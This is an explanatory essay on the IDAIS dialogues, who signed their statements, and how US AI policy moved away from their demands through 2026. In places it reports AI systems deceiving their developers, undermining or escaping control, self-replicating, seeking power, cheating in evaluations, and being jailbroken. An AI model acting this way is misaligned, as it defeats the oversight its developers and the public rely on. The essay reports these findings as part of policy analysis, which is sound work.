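# Western AI safety scientists and their governments since 2025

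## Who signs international AI safety statements, and what it means to represent a government

Since 2023, AI scientists from North America, Europe and China have met several times to write joint statements about the dangers of advanced AI, such as systems that help people build weapons or that their makers can no longer control. They ask governments in China and the West to regulate AI developers and to cooperate with one another. The best-known statements come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which held its first meeting in October 2023 and its fifth in April 2026, both in England. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao, a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing, have signed the statements from all five meetings.

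A Berkeley professor and a Tsinghua professor have agreed five times on what governments should do. Legally, this is not an agreement between the United States and China, because neither man can bind a state. But readers may still take agreement between Western and Chinese scientists as a sign that their governments agree or soon will. Whether that inference is sensible depends on who signs, in what capacity, and how close the governments' positions were to the text when it was published.

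### Track II and the five dialogues

Diplomats call a meeting of this kind Track II, meaning a dialogue on matters of state between people who do not officially represent their governments. Track I is the official channel, used by ministers or their negotiators. People usually compare these meetings to Pugwash, the Cold War conferences at which Western and Soviet scientists discussed nuclear weapons. Pugwash won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* draws that comparison, though Noema is published by the Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted one of the AI meetings and has some reason to think well of them.

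The five meetings so far, with their hosts and the main demand of each:

- Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023. Hosts: the Center for Human-Compatible AI (Russell's research group at Berkeley), FAR AI (a non-profit that works on AI safety) and the Ditchley Foundation. Governments should make developers register models above a capability threshold and submit to independent audits.
- Beijing, 10–11 March 2024. Hosts: the Safe AI Forum, which grew out of FAR AI, and the Beijing Academy of AI. Governments should enforce five "red lines", that is, behaviours or uses of AI that should be off limits everywhere.
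- Venice, 5–8 September 2024. Hosts: the Safe AI Forum and the Berggruen Institute. National AI safety authorities should conclude agreements on how to prepare for emergencies.
- Shanghai, 22–25 July 2025. Hosts: the Safe AI Forum, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. States should agree on red lines that they can verify, with an international body behind them.
- London, 17–19 April 2026. Hosts: the Safe AI Forum and Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative. States should work together to prevent cyberattacks and biological misuse that AI makes possible.

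The details of the first four come from the organisers' site, IDAIS. The details of London come from Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) and Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

Participants usually discuss the risks, agree on a statement and sign it, then present it to people with influence over policy, who have no obligation to respond. In Venice, they presented it to a group of policymakers and to Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. In Beijing and Shanghai, they presented it to senior Chinese officials and company executives. IDAIS does not describe a similar session with US officials at any of the first four meetings.

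FAR AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* lists among the purposes of the first meeting to "inform intergovernmental processes". *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, credits statements such as those of Ditchley and Beijing with having informed later official negotiations. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu and one of the four convenors of IDAIS, went further. He said in FAR AI's announcement of the Venice meeting, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), that many governments, "including China", had drawn on the statements for their policies and regulations. As a convenor, Zhang is not a neutral judge of the meetings' influence, and China is the only government he named.

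### Who signed

The published lists of the first four meetings allow a count. "Western" here means working in North America or Europe, whatever the person's nationality; signatories from Singapore fall in neither camp. Each person counts once per meeting, under the main current post in the list, and the country is the employer's. A former post does not count as an employer. For Ditchley the figures follow the list in Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), because IDAIS now shows some people in jobs they took later. (The law scholar Gillian Hadfield, for example, appears under Johns Hopkins but was still at the University of Toronto for the first two meetings.)

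| | Ditchley 2023 | Beijing 2024 | Venice 2024 | Shanghai 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All signatories | 19 | 24 | 31 | 32 |
| Western signatories | 15 | 10 | 18 | 17 |
| *By employer* | | | | |
| University | 10 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Non-profit body | 4 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| AI company | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Intergovernmental organisation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Western national government | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No employer listed | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
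| *By country of work* | | | | |
| United States | 6 | 5 | 10 | 9 |
| Canada | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| United Kingdom | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Elsewhere in Europe | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| No country listed | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The lists contain 60 Western signatures from 31 people. Half of the signatures belong to people with American employers, and 33 to people at universities. None belongs to anyone listed as a serving official of a Western national government. That finding depends on the lists' descriptions, and five of the 60 entries give no post (Dan Baer and Benjamin Prud'homme, twice each, and Maria Eitel). A second roster, which IDAIS keeps on FAR AI's site, differs in places. For instance, it adds the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song to the Venice signatories. Differences of that size would change a total by about one, and the count of serving officials would still be zero.

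The one contrary report, in Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, counted "UK government officials" among the Beijing signatories. The list includes no such officials, and its two signatories with British posts, Robert Trager and Toby Ord, both give Oxford University as their affiliation.

The non-profit row includes staff of FAR AI and the Safe AI Forum, the two organisations that have run the series. They account for 12 of the 60 signatures, including five of the 18 Western ones on the Venice statement. These staff have no more official status than the professors. The Safe AI Forum is an American charity that says it accepts no money from corporate AI labs.

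A few signatories are exceptions to the academic pattern. Karine Perset, who signed at Ditchley, has been acting head of the AI division at the OECD, the intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. The 2023 list leaves her employer blank. IDAIS now gives her OECD post and also a professorship at MIT, which appears to have been copied by mistake from the entry above hers. Of the people on the Western lists, she comes closest to being a serving official, because governments own the organisation she works for. Sana Khareghani, who also signed at Ditchley, used to run the British government's Office for Artificial Intelligence and had since moved to King's College London. Robinson signed at Venice, as did Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a former justice of California's supreme court. Sebastian Hallensleben, also at Venice,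 chairs the committee that writes European technical standards for AI. Sam Bowman, who signed at Venice and Shanghai, works for the AI company Anthropic. The lists give only a line or two on each person, so other signatories may well be former officials too.

Serving officials can sign these statements. Ong Chen Hui, an assistant chief executive at Singapore's media and technology regulator, signed at Venice, and Kwok-Yan Lam, who directs Singapore's AI safety institute, signed at both Beijing and Venice.

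The larger open letters are signed by the same kind of people. Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranks extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority, was signed by AI experts and other public figures. *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), which calls for an international body to set standards for containing AI models, lists a university and a country for each of the 420 scientists who signed it. The long lists do include a few officials. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* includes a sitting member of the European Parliament and a legal officer at an Italian ministry, whose signature is not understood to commit Italy.

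### Three ways to represent a government

The example of the legal officer suggests that an employer's name is a poor guide to whether someone represents a government. "Represent" covers at least three different relations, and most confusion about joint statements comes from mixing them up.

One way to represent a government is by mandate, meaning the government appointed or authorised the person to speak for it. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, attended the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 with a mandate from Beijing, so what he agreed to there counted as China's agreement.

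A person's stated position can also match the government's, whether or not anyone authorised it. At Ditchley, Russell signed a statement calling for compulsory reporting by the developers of the most powerful models, and President Biden ordered such reporting in the same month. An observer could have learned American policy on that point from Russell's statement, though nobody in Washington had asked him to make it.

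The last is predictive value, which a signature has if learning of it should change an observer's estimate of how likely the government is to adopt the policy endorsed. In the spring of 2024, the newsletter AI Safety in China reasoned this way about Xue Lan, a Tsinghua dean who had just signed the Beijing statement. Because Xue had stressed international "bottom lines" on safety, it inferred that China's diplomats might be open to the idea. This forecast did not require Xue to have a mandate or his view to match any policy that China had announced.

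A person can have a government's mandate without their views matching its position. The countries at the 2023 summit commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on AI risks. Twenty-nine nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a member of its advisory panel, but the independent experts who wrote it had full discretion over the content (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). A government can therefore have its own nominee on the panel and still reject the report's findings.

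The report's chair is Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, who holds the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and has also signed all five IDAIS statements. As chair he carries out a task that governments gave him, but at IDAIS he speaks only for himself. The IDAIS lists print his chairmanship under his name, which makes it slightly easier to assume, wrongly, that his signature carries the authority of that role.

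In 2023, Russell's views matched government policy, but he had no mandate to represent a government. Such a match is fragile, since a government can end it by changing its policy even if the signatory's views stay the same. In principle, a signature can still have predictive value after the match ends. If a government reliably did the opposite of what a professor recommended, his signature would be an excellent predictor of its actions. But most of the Western signatories would sign the same demands under any administration, so their signatures don't help an observer predict what the current one will do.

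### How close the governments stood in 2023 and 2024

Three dates in the autumn of 2023 show how near to each other the scientists and the Western governments were. On 30 October Biden signed his executive order on AI. On 31 October the Ditchley statement came out. On 1 November governments gathered for the British summit at Bletchley Park and issued the Bletchley Declaration, in which they acknowledged that the most capable models could do serious, even catastrophic harm. By the count in Today in the Markets, 28 nations, China among them, agreed at the summit to work together on such risks. On the same day the United States announced its own AI Safety Institute, in the Commerce Department. (Ditchley and Bletchley are easy to mix up. Noema puts the scientists' first meeting at Bletchley Park, which gives it a more official air than it had.)

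Biden signed his order a day before the Ditchley statement was published, so the published statement can hardly have caused it, and the similarities between the two are little evidence of influence. They also differed in several ways. The Ditchley signatories wanted developers to register models above a capability threshold, whereas the order required developers to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to hand over their safety test results. The signatories wanted governments to monitor large data centres, and the order required the owners of very large computing clusters to report where these were and how powerful. The signatories also wanted independent audits, but the order relied on the developers' own tests. Neither the order nor the Bletchley Declaration included two of the scientists' boldest demands, that any system crossing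 a red line be shut down immediately and that companies spend a third of their AI research budget on safety.

Two texts from March 2024 show how a Track II agreement differs from one between governments. On 11 March, 24 signatories in Beijing published IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They wrote that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers about any of this. They wanted a country's access to world markets to depend on whether its rules met a common standard, as checked by an international audit. Ten days later, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the United States introduced the resolution and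 more than 120 countries, including China, co-sponsored it. The resolution covers testing, risk management and the sharing of information about risks, but it is not binding, and the newsletter called it the minimum on which all countries agree.

So in March 2024 the United States and China had agreed on the resolution. It contained far less than the Beijing statement, but the two texts pointed in the same direction. An observer at the time could reasonably have taken the scientists' statement as a rough, exaggerated guide to where governments were heading.

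In Venice that September, the signatories asked national AI safety authorities to convene and commit to model registration, incident reporting and contingency plans. In November the American institute chaired the first meeting of an International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. According to TechRepublic's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*, the members signed a mission statement and reviewed the results of a first joint exercise in testing models, and more than $11 million went to research on AI-generated content. This agenda was much softer than the one the signatories had asked for. The network's members were the United States, Britain, the European Union, Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. China was not a member, which was a large gap even in the good years for a series that exists to bring Chinese and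 Western scientists together.

The last product of this period was the first edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in late January 2025, little more than a week after Donald Trump returned to office. The Associated Press reported that 30 countries backed it, including the United States and China.

Trump had already revoked Biden's order on his first day in office. The network later dropped the word "Safety" from its name, a change the UK government announced when Britain became its coordinator. The signatories changed little. Of the 17 Western signatories at Shanghai in July 2025, 14 had already signed at least one of the three earlier statements, and Bengio and Russell signed again in London the following spring.

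The organisers' choice of scientists is a common explanation for why scientists and governments disagree. It can explain some disagreement in every year, but it cannot by itself explain why the disagreement grew after January 2025. People who accept an invitation to a dialogue on extreme AI risks mostly worry about those risks already, so a statement from them will make scientists look more united and more alarmed than they are. But the organisers selected people this way in 2023 too, when the disagreement with Washington was modest, and largely the same people signed after January 2025.

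Most of the change must have come from the governments, because the Ditchley text of October 2023 already included red lines, independent audits of developers and an international process to coordinate governments. The scientists had also started to ask for more, and by 2025 they wanted an international body to back the red lines.

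## The American change of course: the Paris summit and the renamed safety institute

The US government changed its position on AI in about three weeks. On 20 January 2025 Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on AI, and on 23 January he made AI dominance the official goal. On 11 February his vice president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and the United States declined to sign the summit's closing statement. In June the Commerce Department removed "Safety" from the name of its AI institute.

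The administration plainly rejected the language of AI safety, but its testers kept examining AI models for dangerous abilities at least until the summer of 2026. It is harder to establish what has happened since then, because they have published so little. People often cite the Paris summit and the renaming of the safety institute together as proof that the American government gave up on AI safety, but this confuses rejecting the language of safety with stopping work on the dangers.

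### The two orders of January 2025

The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revoked 78 orders and memoranda from the Biden years on Trump's first day, including Biden's AI order, which is item (ggg). In the opening section Trump complained about diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism", but he didn't mention AI, so it isn't clear from the text what he disliked about the AI order. The revocation still had a large practical effect because it ended the AI order's compulsory reporting, the clearest point on which American policy had matched the Ditchley statement.

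Three days later he gave a reason in the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which described the revoked policies as barriers to American innovation. The order made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", for the stated purposes of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. It also called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The words "safety" and "risk" do not appear in the order, and "safe" appears only where it cites the title of the Biden order.

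In the January order, Trump told three of his advisers (for science, for AI and cryptocurrency, and for national security) to review what agencies had done under Biden and identify any actions that were or might be obstacles to dominance. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions as far as the law allowed, and offer exemptions in the meantime. He gave the same advisers 180 days to write an action plan, which the White House published in July.

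So an activity begun under Biden could survive if it didn't hinder American dominance, regardless of its effect on safety. Because national security was one of the three purposes, the policy left room for tests of whether an AI model could help someone build a weapon. The AI Safety Institute kept its name for another four months.

### What the United States refused to sign in Paris

The AI Action Summit of 10–11 February was the third in the series that began at Bletchley. The scientists' main contribution was the first International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio's team had published between the dominance order and the summit. It covered deliberate misuse of AI, malfunctions (including loss of control) and social effects such as job losses, and it left the choice of policy to governments. No other document by the scientists had as much official standing. American backing for it is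 poor evidence of the Trump administration's views, however, because the administration had only just taken office.

Vance spoke for about fifteen minutes, according to Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). Nover's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025) quotes him as saying, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety." His subject was "AI opportunity". The best-known line of the speech, reproduced in The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*, is "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety".

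Much of Vance's speech was about European regulation, and the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) treated the speech as an attack on it. The two laws he criticised by name were the European Union's privacy regulation and its Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms. He objected that governments used the Digital Services Act to keep adults from seeing what officials considered misinformation. He also warned that partnerships with authoritarian regimes never pay off in the long run, which listeners took as a reference to China. This warning is more directly relevant to the IDAIS statements than his line about hand-wringing, because the dialogues exist to bring about cooperation with China.

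The document that the United States left unsigned was mild. Its full text, on the site of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), carries the names of 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. China, India, Japan and France all signed. Their six priorities were:

- wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides;
- AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy;
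- innovation without excessive market concentration;
- good effects on jobs and growth;
- environmental sustainability;
- coordination between the bodies that govern AI internationally.

They also announced a platform for "public interest AI", an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency, and a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work.

The signatories gave safety one short paragraph. They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments from them, and promised to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity", which roughly means false or misleading content. The word "risks" occurs nowhere else in the text. The text does not mention weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control or the International AI Safety Report. No government that signed committed to registering models, auditing developers or observing a red line. The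 commitment closest to the scientists' demands was a renewed promise to start a global dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel, both under the United Nations.

Headlines like Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration* are therefore misleading. American pressure also can't fully explain why the text contained so little about safety. Kraus (2025) points out in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that France had begun planning the summit well before Trump's election, and that by late 2023 it was already arguing for lighter European rules on general-purpose AI, partly to protect the French start-up Mistral.

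According to Reuters, the Americans did not immediately explain their refusal. Britain, which also stayed out, said it would only sign what was in its national interest. Apart from safety, there was plenty in the text for this administration to dislike: gender equality, linguistic diversity, the UN's development goals, several UN processes, and the promise on information integrity, which is close to what Vance had called a pretext for censorship. Kraus also cites a general distrust of multilateral agreements that goes back to Trump's first term. A government that accepted every one of the scientists' red lines could have refused the Paris statement on any of these grounds. Signing would have had no drawback for a government that rejected them all, so China's signature is little evidence of what Beijing thinks about the red lines.

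Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". Tech.co presents this as dismay at the two refusals, but he was criticising the summit as a whole, so his complaint also applies to the governments that signed. He wanted the next summit to address security threats from AI, social and economic disruption, and how to keep the technology under the control of democratic nations. Bengio and his colleagues had just documented the first two kinds of threat. His call for democratic control is closer to Vance's warning about authoritarian partners than to anything in the IDAIS statements, none of which Amodei had signed when he spoke.

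### From AISI to CAISI to CAISSI

The AI Safety Institute (AISI) that Trump inherited belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It was less concerned with catastrophe than its name suggests. In November 2024 the Commerce Department described the first joint test by the international network of safety institutes. AISI led the test with its British counterpart and Singapore's Digital Trust Centre. The testers checked the academic knowledge of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, its abilities in several languages, and how often it made things up when it was supposed to answer from material supplied to it. The exercise was mainly a trial of testing methods, and the testers reported that small differences in procedure could change the results. AISI also published voluntary guidance on AI-generated content, such as material used for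 fraud or sexual abuse.

AISI led a separate taskforce on the more extreme dangers, set up the same month with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. Its members were to test AI models for abilities relevant to nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological security, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military power. Even under Biden, one of the stated aims was to maintain American leadership in AI. According to NIST, AISI and the British institute also jointly tested a model before its release. AISI had working relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic, and all its arrangements with companies were voluntary.

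Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed AISI the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in an announcement that MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* dates to 3 June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. This is an odd description of AISI. Its guidance and agreements were voluntary, so it is hard to see which innovators it had limited.

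The statement set CAISI six tasks, in summary:

- Write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards.
- Make voluntary agreements with AI developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified tests of abilities that may threaten national security. These tests should focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".
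- Assess American and adversary AI systems, the adoption of foreign ones, and the state of international competition.
- Look for security holes and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors and other covert behaviour.
- Develop and carry out tests with other federal bodies, among them the Departments of Defense and Energy and the intelligence agencies.
- Represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, and ensure American dominance of international AI standards.

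Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, interpreted the new name as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation and speed. MeriTalk understood Lutnick to mean that safety concerns would remain. The task list partly supports both readings. Testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers carried over from the Biden taskforce. The main reversal is the last task, which ordered the renamed institute to resist other countries' rules. Seven months earlier, in November 2024, AISI had taken the chair of a network meant to bring countries' approaches closer together.

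It helps to compare the tasks with the five red lines from the scientists' Beijing statement. Two of the five, help with weapons of mass destruction and autonomous cyberattacks, correspond to dangers that CAISI had instructions to test for. Deception has a partial counterpart in "covert, malicious behavior", but only in adversaries' systems. Systems that copy themselves or seek power are not mentioned. They were also missing from the Commerce Department's description of the taskforce in 2024, so the renaming can't have removed them. (Both lists are open-ended, and the centre's research blog does have an article on AI agents that cheat in evaluations.)

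The word "demonstrable" may explain part of the gap. In June 2025 a specialist could check whether a model gave useful help with a chemical weapon, but loss of control was still mostly a forecast.

In September 2026 Trump signed a directive telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", instead of "artificial intelligence", which led to the institute's next change of name. He told reporters that "the other word is a fake word". Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) notes the likely confusion, since scientists use the same term for systems that surpass humans at every mental task.

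CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* lists CAISI's six tasks nearly word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI" and "NIST staff" in place of a particular NIST laboratory. None of the tasks mentions the danger of AI systems escaping their makers' control, although there had already been reports of this happening by the time of the renaming.

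### Why the testing outlived the word, and who can see it

Kraus offers a reason why an administration might drop the word "safety" but keep the tests. Some Republicans believe that "AI safety" is often a euphemism for left-wing social policy. In April 2025 Senator Ted Cruz accused a non-profit of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" in line with what he called Biden-era censorship, and Lutnick complained of censorship two months later. Someone who holds this view can object to the word and still want to test whether a chatbot will help a terrorist. But Kraus also suggests that the aversion may make the administration suspicious of all talk of AI risk in international settings, even when only a small part of it is politically sensitive. If he is right, the choice of words matters a good deal for the signatories, who have to make their case in those settings.

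Up to the summer of 2026, there is good evidence that work on the dangers continued. That June, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, CAISI was still evaluating models internally and coordinating with other agencies. It had kept its Biden-era relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic and announced that it would also work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company, so on paper it reached more developers than before.

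CAISI has published one of its tests in detail. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is a 21-page study of a Chinese model that anyone can download. The testers judged its cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, an American model released four months earlier. In NIST's (2026) summary, published on 17 July, they reported that the model seemed better than other Chinese models of its type at resisting hijacking and "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They added that people who run such a model on their own machines can get around its safeguards anyway.

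This is a safety finding, though it isn't labelled as one. It also fits the emphasis on American dominance, because it concerns a Chinese product and comes with a chart comparing the best American and Chinese models over time.

By then the White House had begun to restrict what CAISI could say in public. Hindustan Times, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out a new executive order. White House officials had also told it to take down the announcement about Microsoft, Google and Musk's company, though the newspaper did not report that any agreement had lapsed. The centre still published its study of the Chinese model the following month.

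The halt to CAISI's publications reportedly stemmed from concern about the dangers of AI. The executive order was a victory for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who wanted security to count for more in the evaluation of models at a time when new systems such as Anthropic's Mythos could carry out cyberattacks. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI czar, was among those warning that overzealous testing could slow deployment and hinder innovation. The officials who stopped the publications therefore seem to have been more worried about AI than their opponents inside the administration, but they preferred to deal with the dangers through the security agencies. A White House memorandum from the same period left CAISI out of its section on AI threats.

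The state of the centre is the best evidence for neglect. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. That April the administration had hired a former Anthropic researcher as director and removed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since run the centre in addition to NIST. These facts are consistent with an administration that cares little about the work, but also with one that was moving it elsewhere. The story includes no budget figure for the Biden years, so the current budget alone does not prove a cut.

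Two former government officials also told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Their claim is consistent with an earlier report in The Information, which CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed on 12 October. The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. However, an informal request is weaker than a transfer, and neither story establishes that the White House has changed a test result.

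Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear it could do so to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president might give the centre more influence and money. Either could be happening, and outsiders have little way to tell which. The Associated Press found that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and Congress had been asking why since August. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

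Nobody outside the government can say with confidence how much testing it still does, and its silence doesn't prove that the testing has stopped. Even if the testing continues in full, it doesn't give the signatories what they asked for, because one government runs the tests on voluntary terms and keeps them to itself. At Ditchley the signatories asked for independent audits, and in Beijing they asked for an international audit that other countries could rely on.

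## The Shanghai statement and the American AI Action Plan, July 2025

Over five days in July 2025, the scientists and the US and Chinese governments set out their positions on AI. IDAIS met in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July. On 23 July, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which Trump had ordered in January. On 26 July, China released its Global AI Governance Action Plan at Shanghai's annual World AI Conference.

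The three texts are easy to compare because no government changed its policy between their dates. The timing also rules out most kinds of influence. Trump's advisers had finished their plan before the scientists finished their statement, and Chinese officials had presumably settled theirs before the dialogue ended. So a resemblance between the statement and either plan doesn't show that anyone in government took the scientists' advice.

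### The claim and the three demands

The signatories' main claim was that some current AI systems show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". By this they meant that the systems can deceive their developers or get around their restrictions, and tend to do so when given the chance. Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter issue about the week's events, notes that earlier IDAIS statements had placed such dangers largely in the future. Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse, signed the statement, so the newsletter is not a neutral source.

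According to IDAIS, the signatories supported the claim with several examples and case studies. Such evidence can show that a behaviour occurs, but not how common it is. The signatories mostly stayed within that limit, writing that "some" systems undermine control today and that more advanced ones "may deceive humans and escape our control" in future.

They wanted governments to require developers of advanced models to provide safety assurance. Developers would have to evaluate their models rigorously, "red-team" them (deliberately try to make them misbehave) and monitor them before and after release. Sam Bowman of Anthropic and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese start-up Stepfun, signed the statement, although such a rule would presumably bind their own companies.

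They also wanted global red lines that outsiders can verify, with an international body to coordinate standards and checks. A framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory, one of the hosts, released with Concordia at the World AI Conference suggests how someone might check a red line. The researchers listed dangerous abilities and behaviours, including self-replication and strategic deception, and set red lines and early-warning indicators for them. They then tested 18 leading models for signs of crossing either. A laboratory can run these tests on any model it has access to, but states would need to agree on some form of inspection to cover unreleased models held by companies in other countries.

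The last demand was for research on AI that is "safe by design", meaning that developers make it safe from the start instead of adding safeguards later. The claim about deception makes this more pressing, because a good test result is weaker evidence of safety if a model can deceive its testers.

### What the White House published

The American plan is titled "Winning the Race". The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with a quotation from Trump, who calls it a national security imperative to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". In the White House's announcement, *White House Unveils America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Secretary of State Marco Rubio called winning the race "non-negotiable". Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, summarizes the plan's three pillars as innovation, infrastructure, and international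 diplomacy and security.

The plan is a list of recommended actions for federal agencies and has no legal force of its own. The recommendations that favour the scientists are evidence of what the administration intended, which may differ from what agencies later did.

The American AI Action Plan has something to offer AI safety scientists, though it uses little of their vocabulary. Its three pillars, as reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), contain the word "safety" only once, in the phrase "safety-critical". The plan uses "alignment" in an instruction to study whether Chinese models show "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points", whereas AI safety researchers use the word to mean getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend.

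The table below sorts the scientists' demands by how the White House treated them. "Endorsed" means that it recommended what they asked for, "partly endorsed" that it recommended something that went in the same direction but not as far, "ignored" that it made no recommendation either way, and "opposed" that it recommended something incompatible with the demand. The demands for safety assurance and red lines are split across several rows because the White House treated their parts differently.

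| What the signatories asked for | What the American plan contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation and red-teaming of advanced models | Federal tests of leading models for cyber risks and weapons risks, in partnership with developers | Partly endorsed |
| Monitoring of models after release | Sharing of known AI vulnerabilities and preparation for AI incidents, but no monitoring duty for developers | Partly endorsed |
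| A legal requirement on developers to do these things | Repeal of rules that hinder AI; release decisions left to developers | Opposed |
| Global red lines | No list of forbidden uses or behaviours | Ignored |
| An international body for standards and verification | Diplomacy against "burdensome regulations" and Chinese influence in existing bodies | Opposed |
| Research on AI that is safe by design | Research on interpretability, control and robustness | Partly endorsed |

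No demand earns a plain "endorsed". Research comes closest, and a more generous reader could upgrade it.

### Tests, but no duty to pass them

The White House wrote that the most powerful AI systems may soon pose new national security risks in cyberattacks and in the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It told CAISI to work with AI developers and other agencies to evaluate leading models for these risks. It also wanted federal agencies to recruit leading AI researchers so they could keep doing these evaluations well. CAISI appears in more than a dozen of the recommendations in AGORA's copy of the plan. The Commerce Department had removed "Safety" from the center's name seven weeks earlier.

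The AI Action Plan justifies the tests on the grounds that America leads in AI, so the dangers in American models are a preview of what its adversaries will have. By this argument, an administration that worried only about foreign threats would still need to test American models.

However, these tests mostly measure what a model could help a person do, whereas the Shanghai claim was about what a model does against its developers' wishes. Like CAISI's task list, the plan includes checks for hidden malicious behaviour only in adversaries' systems. None of its recommendations mentions deception by an American model or the loss of human control. The closest is a proposed hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for transparency, "use control" and security holes, among other things.

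The two texts are incompatible on whether governments should compel AI developers. The White House told agencies to find and revise or repeal anything that "unnecessarily" hinders the development or deployment of AI, and to consider a state's AI rules before giving it AI-related funding. It also told officials to review the Federal Trade Commission's investigations from the Biden years, in case these rested on theories of liability that burden innovation. It justified revoking Biden's AI order by saying that the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". It also wrote that whether and how to release a model is "fundamentally up to the developer", which rules out requiring a model to pass an evaluation first.

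A few points in these passages could help the scientists. The White House said that it would not interfere with states that pass "prudent laws", as long as these don't unduly restrict innovation. It also said that regulators should over time explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI, and a regulator who wanted to demand test results could cite that sentence. But the administration has not gone in that direction. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes an executive order of June 2026 under which developers may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before its release. The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing.

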